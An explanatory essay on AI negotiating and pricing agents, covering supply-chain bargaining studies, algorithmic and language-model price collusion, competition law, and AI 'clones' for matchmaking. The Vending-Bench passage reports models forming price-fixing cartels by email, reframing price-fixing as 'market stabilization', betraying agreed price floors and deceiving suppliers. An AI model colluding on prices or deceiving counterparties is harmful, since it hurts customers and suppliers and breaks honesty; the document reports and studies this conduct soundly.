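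The contracts the agents agreed on were not fully efficient. Buyers with high demand ordered an average of 74 units instead of the efficient 80, and more than one in eight of their orders were over 20% too small. Excluding losses from delay, poor contract terms accounted for 63% of the surplus the agents lost, and failed negotiations accounted for 24%.

Sellers were bad at screening buyers. When sellers made the first offer, they proposed 60.5 units on average. That is about halfway between the best order for a buyer with high demand and the best for one with low demand, so it suited neither. Buyers who made the first offer did much better, proposing 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. Some buyers with high demand pretended it was low, according to a model that classified their stated reasoning. But they did so least when they were impatient, even though that is when lying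 is profitable.

Most of the deals that lost money came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that don't reason at length before answering. In one, a buyer offered 2,400 for 40 units that would bring in only 2,161 on average. In another, a seller offered 45 units for 900, although they cost 1,350 to make. A simple program that checks the arithmetic would catch both mistakes.

### Who gets the surplus

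The agents split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. In theory, a buyer much less patient than the seller should get about 13% of the surplus, but buyers using the models got 40%. A buyer much more patient than the seller should get 91%, but got 71%. Such an agent helps a firm in a weak bargaining position, such as a small supplier that urgently needs the order, and hurts a firm in a strong one.

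The choice of model mattered too. The table shows the buyer's share when the three strongest models negotiated in every combination.

| Buyer's agent | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

In Liang and Xu's negotiations, Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against any given seller, and GPT-5.2 was the best seller or within half a percentage point of it. In the delegation game, a buyer who cared only about its share would therefore choose Qwen3-Max, the seller would choose GPT-5.2, and the buyer would get 59%. The ranking could change if delay were expensive, because Qwen3-Max took longest when it bought from another company's model. Liang and Xu consider Gemini the strongest when models from different companies meet, because its buyers averaged 67%, but that average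 includes negotiations with Qwen3-Max sellers, which conceded more than the others to every buyer.

So a firm can't pick the best agent from a single ranking of model strength, although among OpenAI's models the stronger one won more in both roles, as the stronger model did in Project Deal. These models are no longer the newest, and their successors may bargain differently. A firm would need to repeat the test whenever either side changed its model.

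Principals can also change the result through their instructions. For a buyer that actually loses 10% of its profit with each round of delay, five of the nine models earned more, on average, when their instructions overstated that loss. This is Schelling's idea of sending an agent whose interests differ from one's own. In the experiment, however, the other side also knew the stated cost, which a real supplier normally wouldn't.

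### People, language models and a specialised program

Theory can show how far agents fall short of the best possible result, but not whether a human buyer would do better. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a study led from Google DeepMind, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared agents with people in the coloured-chip game described earlier. They had 216 people play in groups of three, then gave groups of agents the same starting chips and values. The agents were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a specialised *Bayesian* program, which updates its estimates of the other players' values as it observes their decisions.

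The program started with every possible set of values for the other players. After each acceptance or refusal, it ruled out the values that would have made that decision irrational. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain, given the chance that someone would accept.

The Bayesian agents realised 74–80% of the possible surplus, depending on the number of chip colours. People and GPT-4o realised 54–69%, and Gemini 42–45%. With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%, but they traded differently. People mostly proposed to swap equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the others often refused.

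Generosity put GPT-4o at a disadvantage even among other generous agents, because it often traded away chips that it later needed for a better deal. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a player gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones, and then had too few red chips left to accept an offer worth $2.00. Asking the models to consider several proposals before choosing one didn't help much.

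Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how much a generous model would lose to a hard bargainer. That loss should matter more to a firm than the group's total, which would be the same even if the firm's agent gave everything away. The Bayesian program also knew the range from which the game drew every player's values, which is an unusual advantage. Still, its success supports Pactum's older design, in which a formula determines what terms are worth. Qian and colleagues likewise suggest combining language models with such tools.

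### New negotiations or the same mistake thousands of times

The best argument for automated procurement is that it allows negotiations that wouldn't otherwise happen. On a $20,000 contract, a saving of 1.5% is $300, which would hardly pay for a day of a buyer's time. According to a Procurement Magazine interview (2026) that promotes Pactum's approach, companies don't negotiate with the vast majority of their suppliers.

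But Walmart's savings don't show that these negotiations create value. A lower price only moves money from the supplier to Walmart, and later payment can leave the two worse off in total. If a small supplier borrows at 10% a year and Walmart borrows at 5%, waiting another 35 days for payment costs the supplier about 0.96% of the bill and saves Walmart only about 0.48%. The supplier might still gain overall if it got something in return, such as more business, but the published averages don't include what suppliers received.

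Suppliers seem to like the process. ASCM reports that more than 80% find it straightforward, and Pactum claims that 82% preferred it to negotiating with a person. This is some evidence that Walmart doesn't simply force bad terms on them, though a supplier can find a negotiation easy and still get a bad deal. According to a teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management, Walmart and Maersk had difficulty maintaining supplier relationships.

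The main argument against automation is that the same agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of contracts. Suppose a firm signs 2,000 contracts and each price is off by $1,000 in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about $45,000. If an agent instead overpays by $500 on every contract, the firm loses $1 million.

Such a mistake is also easier to find and fix than the separate habits of many human buyers. If contract prices varied by about $1,000, checking 100 contracts would usually reveal an average overpayment of $500, and the firm could correct it everywhere by changing one set of instructions. But the firm has to know what a good price would have been. Participants in Project Deal mostly didn't notice the cost of a weaker agent, and a procurement department could miss it too.

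Spending limits would stop a seller's agent from accepting less than cost, but not from accepting a small share of the surplus. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the seller's agent never accepted less than cost, but it kept only 9% of the surplus for the seller.

A firm also cannot assume that the bias it finds in one test of an agent will stay the same. When Liang and Xu doubled the retail price to 120, the buyer's share rose from 40% to 67% with GPT-4o-mini on both sides, but only from 38% to 41% with GPT-5.2. A firm that had tested GPT-4o-mini only on low-margin goods would have misjudged how it bargains over high-margin ones.

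I think the case for automating small, standard purchases is strong when the firm knows the going price and checks a sample of contracts. The case is weaker for unusual goods, where the firm has no good way to notice that it is overpaying.

A company could test this by randomly assigning its small suppliers to automated negotiation, a human buyer or renewal on the old terms. It would need to track prices, payment dates, delivery and disputes for at least a year, including for suppliers that refused to negotiate or stopped selling to it. It would also need data on suppliers' costs, perhaps collected by an outside researcher, to tell whether its savings came out of their profits.

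Firms could look for repeated mistakes by asking experienced buyers to estimate fair prices for a random sample of contracts without seeing what the agent had agreed. If the agent's prices were mostly above the estimates, or mostly below them, the agent would have a bias. Firms could also use each new model with randomly chosen suppliers first, and record which model, if any, each supplier used. If prices jumped only among those suppliers, that would show the new model had changed the terms.

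## Do sellers' agents keep prices high?

A buyer whose agent bargains badly can still get a good price if sellers compete for the order. The buyer loses that protection if the sellers' agents learn not to undercut one another. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when prices stay above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

### How high prices can last without an agreement

Most of the experiments use versions of one simulated market. In the basic version, two sellers offer slightly different products that cost 1 to make, and they set prices at the same time, round after round. Seller 1 sells

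q₁ = 100·x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x_i = e^((2 − p_i)/μ)

Here p_i is seller i's price, and μ, usually 0.25, measures how much more buyers will pay for the product they prefer. The 1 stands for people who buy nothing.

In the competitive outcome, each seller chooses its best price given the other's, and both charge 1.47 and earn 22.29 a round. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 each. But either seller could then cut its price to 1.66 and earn 41, leaving the other with about 20.

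The threat of punishment can prevent undercutting. Suppose each seller charges 1.92 until somebody undercuts, and 1.47 forever after. A seller who undercuts gains 7.25 once and loses 11.46 in every later round. If a seller values profit one round later at a fraction δ of profit now, the future loss is worth 11.46·δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 7.25 whenever δ is above 0.39. A shop that reprices every day hardly discounts tomorrow's profit, so it would stay at 1.92. Nobody has to propose this arrangement, but both sellers have to expect it. Charging 1.47 in every round is also an equilibrium, so we can't tell from theory alone which price the agents will reach.

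### From learning algorithms to language models

Emilio Calvano and three colleagues studied this market in 2020 with *Q-learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, p), of what it will earn in the long run if it charges p after seeing last round's prices, s. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After earning a profit π and seeing the new prices s′, it updates the estimate:

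new Q(s, p) = (1 − α)·Q(s, p) + α·(π + δ·max Q(s′, p′))

Here α sets the speed of learning, and the last term is the best estimate for any price p′ it could charge next.

Two of these programs, starting with no knowledge of the market, learned to charge well above 1.47. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. But the learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and few firms could run that many with real customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) notes other economists' argument that programs can also end up with high prices because they experiment too little.

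A language model doesn't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent was given its cost, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its rival was a computer, and it couldn't send messages. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

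The researchers compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price and the joint-profit price. The other replaced the reminder with a warning against actions that would undermine profit. It led to higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and profits close to the joint maximum. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, so a firm could cause it by accident. Asking the model beforehand wouldn't necessarily reveal this risk, since ChatGPT's answer to the researchers was that it would not lead them to collude.

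When Fish and colleagues added to the first prompt that earlier profit is always better, the average price barely changed, although in theory sellers who care less about the future should collude less. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the second prompt in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79.

When agents with the two prompts competed, the one with the reminder charged less and earned more. So a seller may earn more with the more competitive prompt, even though the two sellers would earn less if both used it.

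### Price wars that rarely come

Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with one of these warnings. The agents then charged about 0.04 more on average than they had originally. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

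The agents seem to set prices as if rivals would punish a cut more harshly than they do. With the prompt that produced the highest prices, a cut of 0.10 by one agent led the other to cut by only about 0.01 in the next round. If large cuts had the same proportional effect, a seller who dropped from 1.92 to 1.66 and stayed there would eventually bring its rival down to only about 1.87, and would then earn about 39 a round instead of 33.75. The price changes in these data were mostly small, and a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction, but Lee found similar restraint. After the first 30 rounds, Claude agents lowered their own price in response to only 18% of new undercuts, and Gemini agents did so in response to 22%.

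High prices that depend on this kind of caution could collapse once one agent tries undercutting and finds that nothing happens.

### More sellers and different models

The main objection to these experiments is that markets with two identical agents make collusion look easier than it is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built on DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one agent cared mainly about immediate profit, and 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Replacing one agent with a Q-learning program reduced the increase to between 2% and 8%. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, though they took longer to reach that level. Four raised them by 11% and five by 3%.

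Theory also predicts that more sellers make collusion harder. With four sellers in the market described earlier, the competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05. A seller that undercuts the others can now take customers from three rivals, so δ has to be above about 0.56, instead of 0.39, to deter this.

Lee's experiment is the best reply to the objection. It used four sellers and the cheapest models from four companies, with their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each market ran for 200 rounds, and Lee repeated it 20 times. The table shows some results for the last 50 rounds. A profit index of 0% means competitive profits, and 100% means the sellers' maximum joint profits.

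| Sellers' agents | Profit index | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers made low profits because their prices drifted far above 2.05 and drove customers away. This left buyers worse off than under a well-run cartel. Four of the Gemini runs had a similar problem and stayed at 3.00, every Gemini agent's opening price.

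The choice of model may matter more than the number of sellers. Lee's four DeepSeek agents charged about 13% above the competitive price, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with four sellers. Four Claude agents charged about 43% above the competitive price.

Using different models does not reliably prevent high prices either. Gemini and Claude earned more together than either did in a market where every seller used the same model, while the market with one of each model was nearly competitive. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Lee found no mixture that differed significantly from the average of its models' separate markets. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

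The model that charges the most doesn't necessarily earn the most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to settle at the highest price, and its Claude and DeepSeek rivals charged a little less and took some of its customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A seller who knew this might choose DeepSeek, but if all four did, the profit index would be only 24%. The sellers would be worse off, as in the delegation game where both sides buy stronger agents, but here their customers would benefit. Lee assigned the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether real sellers would choose this way.

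Evidence from real markets also points to this risk. Lee describes a study in which Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The software did not use language models. Still, many customers have only two nearby sellers, so experiments with two sellers are relevant to them.

### Dividing the market

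Sellers can also avoid competition by specialising in different products. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied two firms that each chose how much of the same two goods to produce. The price of a good was 100 minus half the total quantity. In the main version, each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50.

If the firms compete in both goods, each price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm produces only the good it can produce at lower cost, prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Either firm could re-enter the other's market and earn an extra 200 a round until the other retaliated. When the firms divide the market, buyers lose about a third of their surplus, but total surplus falls by only about 3% because the lower-cost firm produces all of each good.

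Lin and colleagues tested six models by having two copies of each play the game for 50 rounds. The agents could not communicate. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up selling a single good, and buyers' surplus was 27% lower than under competition. Firms that had left a market never returned. Many of the models divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers. GPT-4.1 agents divided the markets even when the two costs were 49 and 50, so a large cost advantage wasn't necessary.

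### When agents can write to each other

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, competing models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email each other, and their instructions are to do whatever it takes to make money. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices.

Later models differed widely in their willingness to fix prices. In the five runs that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in an earlier test. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then considered presenting it as "market stabilization". In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a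 gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

Fable 5 still finished behind both rivals in the Arena. An agreement to fix prices does little for a seller if the other side breaks it. In a later game, where all the models paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026).

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the newest of these results, reports no collusion among the three models, though all of them deceived their suppliers. The models played only four games, and the outcome might change with other opponents.

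Agents could also rig bids in procurement auctions, where the supplier with the lowest bid wins the contract. Suppose two suppliers bid every month for a contract that costs either of them 60 to fulfil and is worth 100 to the buyer. Competition would push the price close to 60. If they take turns winning at 100, each averages 20 a month. A supplier could bid 99 out of turn and earn 39 that month, but would lose the steady income if the other retaliated.

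The closest evidence comes from other kinds of auction. Fish and colleagues had two agents repeatedly bid to buy an item that both valued equally, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. Theory predicts that both will bid the full value and make no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments often bid much less, and together earned about 23% of the item's value, compared with about 1% for agents told that higher bids win more often. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers' agents with a chat channel proposed minimum prices and in one game insisted on taking turns. These results make bid-rigging plausible, but a procurement auction would also have suppliers with different costs and a buyer who can reject every bid.

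### What buyers' agents could change

The pricing experiments represent customers with a formula, so they can't show whether buyers' agents would bring down high prices. But the formula can show what might happen if buyers became more willing to switch. With μ at 0.25, a seller that charges 0.10 less than its rival sells about 1.5 times as much as the rival. If buyers' agents compared prices so carefully that the same discount led it to sell 2.7 times as much, μ would be 0.10.

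| | Ordinary buyers | Buyers with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.20 |
| Joint-profit price | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Profit from colluding, per round | 34 | 38 |
| Profit from undercutting, once | 41 | 57 |
| Profit during punishment, per round | 22 | 10 |
| δ needed to prevent undercutting | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The agents save buyers a lot when sellers compete, but hardly lower the price when sellers collude. They also barely make collusion harder to sustain, because they make undercutting more tempting but the price war that follows more costly for the undercutter.

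Haggling may do more to lower prices, because it lets a seller offer discounts that its rivals can't see. If a rival needed ten rounds to notice, the undercutter could collect the extra profit ten times before the punishment began, and δ would have to be above about 0.91 to deter it. Keppo and colleagues found a smaller price increase when one seller had less data, which is consistent with this. But a rival might still notice quickly that its own sales had fallen, especially in a market with steady demand.

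But some ways of haggling could keep prices high. If a buyer's agent always takes a lower quote back to its current seller, and that seller always matches it, the seller who offered the lower price wins no customers and has no reason to offer it again. Sellers would still have a reason to offer lower prices if buyers' agents sometimes switched even after the current seller matched the quote.

Sellers can also exploit predictable buyers' agents without colluding. In the restaurant experiment, agents usually took the first proposal they received. Suppose two sellers offer a good that costs them 60 to supply and is worth 100 to each of 100 buyers. Sixty buyers' agents accept the first offer, 30 from each seller, and the other 40 compare both prices. A seller that charges 100 makes a profit of 40 on each of at least 30 sales, or 1,200 in total. A seller that cut its price and won all 40 careful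 buyers would have 70 customers, but would earn less than 1,200 at any price below about 77. So neither seller would go below that price, and the careful buyers would pay more because the others didn't compare. If every agent compared both offers, competition would bring the price down to 60.

An experiment could test this by replacing the demand formula with buyers' agents and varying how widely they search, whether sellers can see each other's discounts, and how often buyers switch.

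### When both sides use copies of one model

Some people worry that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent built on the same model will be lenient with each other. If both concede the same amount, the price doesn't change and neither the buyer nor the seller loses. If only one agent is lenient, the party it represents loses. Both parties can lose if the agents settle before finding better terms or stop looking for better trading partners.

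In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, three models played every combination of buyer and seller, which allows a rough check on whether a model favours one side when it negotiates with itself. If being the same model made no difference, each model's average results against all opponents would predict a buyer's share of about 39% for two GPT-5.2 agents, 54% for two Gemini 3 Pro agents and 88% for two Qwen3-Max agents. The actual shares were 38%, 54% and 91%, so there is little sign that these models favoured one side. The comparison could not detect mutual leniency, because equal concessions would leave the shares unchanged.

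Other evidence is less direct. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on standard games. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Affonso concludes that cooperative models don't demand less in bargaining. However, Anthropic's models, which were the most cooperative, demanded 32–41% of the amount to be divided, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. A generally cooperative model may therefore concede too much, whichever model its opponent uses.

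Lee cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which sellers' agents colluded about as much when they ran the same model as when they ran models from different companies. This is some evidence that copies of a model don't give each other special treatment, but it may not apply to a buyer and a seller, because rival sellers both gain from a high price, while a buyer wants a low one.

The evidence is thin, and none of these studies set out to test leniency between a buyer and a seller. A proper test would have each model bargain over the same goods with a copy of itself and with other models, tell only some agents which model they face, and measure both the price and any better deals they missed. Two copies of a model might also misjudge a good in the same way, so the test would need goods with known values to distinguish a shared mistake from leniency.

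### What competition law covers

Competition law mainly targets agreements. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. A seller can legally watch its rivals' prices and decide independently to keep its own high. Lee (October 2026) describes antitrust law as generally requiring an agreement, so firms whose agents behaved like those in Fish and colleagues' market would probably not have broken the law.

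Firms whose agents emailed each other to agree on a minimum price would be in a much weaker legal position. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, who warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Using the same pricing software as a competitor isn't automatically illegal either. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same software. Sharing private data through the software is riskier. Keppo and colleagues note that the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information-sharing. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents.

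California and New York passed stricter laws in 2025. California's law covers shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data. It bans using them as part of a conspiracy and bans pressuring others to adopt the prices they recommend. New York's law covers rented homes. It treats landlords as having agreed not to compete if they knowingly or recklessly follow software that coordinates their rents, so it comes closer to covering landlords who never dealt with each other directly. Courts may have narrowed or blocked parts of these laws since they passed.

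Lawmakers who banned tacit collusion itself would have to decide which firm to hold responsible. Punishing the firm that raised its price first might spare the firms that gained most. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini sellers led the price increases, but the Claude and DeepSeek sellers earned more.

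## Can an agent stand in for a person in dating and other matters of taste?

A dating agent first has to work out whom its principal would like, which most people couldn't write down, whereas a buyer's agent that knows what a good is worth to its principal only has to find it and get a low price. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) studies platforms that train an AI imitation of each user, called a *clone*, on that user's personal data. The platform compares the clones and introduces the people whose clones suit each other best. It can consider thousands of candidates, while a person can meet only a few, but it knows each candidate less well than a person would from meeting them.

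Liang describes a person by k traits, such as sense of humour, punctuality or attitude to religion. Each trait is a number, so a person is a point in a space with k dimensions. The person looking for a partner is at the centre, and everyone else is spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 around them. The closer two people are, the better the match.

Someone who searches in person meets m people at random, judges each correctly and picks the closest match. On the platform, each person's clone has their real traits plus a random error in each one, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The platform picks the person whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone, but the searcher is matched with the real person.

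### One trait

With a single trait, distances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that one random person is farther away than r is 1 − r, and the chance that all m are is (1 − r)^m. Adding up these chances over every r gives the expected distance to the closest of them:

∫₀¹ (1 − r)^m dr = 1/(m + 1)

The expected distance is 0.5 after one meeting, 0.2 after four and 0.05 after nineteen. It approaches zero as the searcher has more meetings.

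The platform's error doesn't vanish in this way. Liang proves that people whose clones are closer together are also closer on average in reality, so the platform can do no better than find two clones that match perfectly. If a candidate's real position is x and the two clones' errors combine to z, the clones are x + z apart. A perfect match means that x = −z, so the errors exactly cancel the real difference between the two people. The combined error has a standard deviation of √2·σ and an average size of about 1.13σ, which is therefore the expected distance to the match, even with infinitely many clones.

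If σ is 0.05, the expected distance with clones is 0.056. Meeting 17 people gives an expected distance of 1/18, which is slightly less. If σ is 0.1, meeting eight people is enough to do better than the clones. Liang shows that for any number of traits, some finite number of meetings beats an infinite pool of clones. However many clones there are, their error can approach zero only if they become more accurate.

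Part of the error arises because clones represent both people. If the searcher talked to the other clones personally and judged them as accurately as real people, only one clone's error would matter. The expected distance would fall to 0.04, and it would take 25 meetings to do better.

### Many traits

With k traits, the share of people within distance r of the searcher is r^k, where the maximum distance is 1. With 100 traits, only about one person in 38,000 is within 0.9, so nearly everyone is almost the same distance from the searcher.

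One random person is at an expected distance of k/(k + 1). The better of two is closer by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)), which is roughly 1/(2k) when k is large. So a second meeting helps less and less, but the platform's advantage shrinks even faster. When two clones match perfectly, the likelihood that the real person is at distance r is proportional to

r^(k−1) · e^(−r²/(4σ²))

The first factor arises because far more people are near the edge than near the centre. The second arises because large errors are less likely than small ones, and it contains all the information from the clones. As k grows, the first factor outweighs the second, and the platform's pick becomes almost random. With enough traits, meeting two people therefore beats using a platform of any size.

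Liang simulated a platform with 10,000 clones and σ at 0.05. The table gives the expected distance to the match, so lower is better.

| Traits | One random person | Better of two people met | Best of 10,000 clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.335 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.868 | 0.366 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9849 | 0.9818 |
| 150 | 0.9934 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 |
| 500 | 0.9980 | 0.9970 | 0.9979 |

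Matching people through their clones works much better than choosing the better of two people when there are ten traits, but worse when there are about 150. With that many traits, the choice of match hardly matters, since even a random person is only 0.003 farther away than the better of two.

The crossover at 150 also depends on the size of the pool. By Liang's formula, an infinite pool would stay ahead until there were about 600 traits. With 150 traits, searching that pool would turn up someone at a distance of about 0.86. Only about one person in several billion is that close, so no real platform could find such a match.

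### Whether more traits make clones worse

Everyone in the model is within a distance of 1 of the searcher, however many traits there are, so each trait must vary less as the number of traits grows. With one trait, people differ from the searcher by a standard deviation of 0.58. With 150 traits, they differ by only 0.08 per trait, while the combined error of two clones is still 0.07. The clones in the lower rows of the table are therefore much less accurate, relative to the differences they have to detect, than those in the first row.

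The result can reverse if the errors stay in proportion. Suppose traits vary independently on bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the combined error is 0.5 per trait. The correlation between the real squared distance and the one the platform sees is then 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, however many traits there are. With many traits, the best of 10,000 clones would belong to someone about 3.1 standard deviations closer than average. The better of two people met in person would be 0.56 standard deviations closer, and matching the platform would take more than 500 meetings.

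Random points are far apart in high dimensions under many assumptions, and Liang argues that this makes the mechanism general. But this distance alone doesn't make clones useless. Their usefulness depends on how quickly a model's picture of someone becomes less accurate as more of that person's personality becomes relevant, which has to be measured.

### Similar tastes, shared errors and a first date

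The model assumes that people want partners like themselves, but the same mathematics covers someone who wants an opposite if the scale for each trait puts the preferred value at the centre. Liang leaves open what happens when some traits count more than others. If only ten traits mattered much, the second row of the table would apply, where clones do far better than two meetings.

Liang cites work by Samantha Joel and colleagues as evidence that compatibility can't be reduced to a few traits. In their 2017 study, people answered questionnaires covering more than 100 traits and preferences before speed dating. A computer could partly predict who would like people in general and who would be generally liked, but not which pairs would be attracted to each other. Perhaps attraction depends on many traits, as Liang suggests. It may also depend on things that nobody can report before meeting,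 in which case even a very long interview wouldn't fix the clone.

Liang's results still hold even if the errors aren't independent because the searcher's clone makes the same mistake in every conversation. An error that all clones share can be harmless. If a model makes everyone sound a little more cheerful than they are, the differences between people stay the same. It is worse if the model misses the same trait in everyone. If it leaves out whether people want children, it will match people who disagree about this, and a larger pool won't help.

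The strangest assumption is that the search ends with the clone's recommendation, since people using a dating service normally meet before they commit. Suppose the platform has one trait to judge, an unlimited pool and σ of 0.05. If a searcher meets two of its best matches and picks the better one, the expected distance is 0.033, which would otherwise take about 29 random meetings. Liang conjectures that such a shortlist would help little when there are very many traits, because the people on it would be nearly random, but this conjecture has the same problem with the scale of the errors.

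The comparison is also generous to in-person dating because it assumes that first dates don't mislead. If they do, meeting more people won't eliminate the error either.

### Whether the other person says yes

Liang's model leaves out the need for a partner to agree to the match. Liang expects this requirement to weaken the case for platforms, because each candidate's own clone is considering many other people at the same time. But an agent might learn who is likely to be interested.

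Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, simulated a marriage market with 50 men and 50 women, all played by language models. Each had an age, income, education, family background, housing status and level of attractiveness, based mostly on Chinese population data. An agent saw a few candidates at a time and scored them. It then multiplied how much better each candidate was than its current partner or minimum standard by the estimated chance of a yes, and proposed to the candidate with the highest result. It improved its estimate of the chance of a yes after every answer.

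These agents reached an average welfare score of 56.0. The standard procedure for producing a stable matching, which requires everyone's complete rankings in advance, reached 54.9. Agents that pursued whomever they liked most, regardless of how likely that person was to say yes, scored 55.9, so learning who would reciprocate added very little.

Fan and colleagues ran their dating experiment without real daters. They based the agents' tastes on a published study of how Chinese men and women choose partners, then checked the agents' rankings against a formula derived from the same study. The rankings agreed with the formula, which shows that a language model can apply a description of what men or women want on average. But a dating agent has to know what its own user wants, and one that relied on these averages would introduce many of its users to the wrong people.

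### People with more data about them

Platforms know some users much better than others, because some people post a lot online and others post little or refuse to share what they post. Liang models this as two equally large groups whose real traits have the same distribution but whose clones differ in accuracy. In the model, the group with the more accurate clones gets matched more.

Random errors tend to increase the distance between clones. The average squared distance between two clones is the real squared distance plus k, the number of traits, times the variance of the combined error on each trait. Suppose the standard deviation of the error, σ, is 0.05 for the searcher and the better-known group, and 0.1 for the other group. With 100 traits, the average squared distance to a clone is about 1.5 in the better-known group and 2.2 in the other. People with less accurate clones therefore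 look less compatible with everyone than they really are.

With an unlimited pool, the chance that the match comes from the better-known group is

P_R / (P_R + P_P)

where P_R and P_P are the chances that the combined error is smaller than 1 for the better-known and the less-known group. Two clones can match perfectly only if a real difference cancels the error, and no real difference is larger than 1. In the example, the better-known group gets 50% of the matches with 10 traits, 66% with 80 and 93% with 100.

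This bias helps the searcher, because when two people's clones are equally far from the searcher's, the person with the more accurate clone is closer in reality, but it hurts people who shared little data. A user who values privacy may therefore have to choose between giving up data and being overlooked, and withholding data becomes a greater disadvantage if most others share everything.

Real models may make a different kind of error. A language model with little information about someone may fill the gaps with typical traits, so the person's clone would seem average instead of odd. A searcher with ordinary tastes might then get too many introductions to people the platform has little information about. Either way, how often someone is chosen depends on how much information the platform has about them, as well as on what they are like.

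### Books instead of partners

The best evidence on how well an agent learns someone's taste comes from a book swap, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Claude-powered agents then pitched the books, haggled and agreed swaps on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy.

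Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with their agent's ranking of the same books. For any two books, the agent and its principal preferred the same one 61% of the time. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, while guessing would have got 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, which is fair, but the result is much closer to guessing than to perfect agreement.

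An agent can make up for some of this by looking at more books. If people's enjoyment of books and the agent's estimates both follow bell curves, 61% agreement means a correlation of about 0.34 between them. The agent would then need about 13 books to find one as good as its principal would choose from two. It would need about 100 books to match the principal's choice from three, and about 2,000 to match a choice from five. The agent is therefore useful to someone who would only look at two or three books, but it would need a large library to help someone who enjoys browsing.

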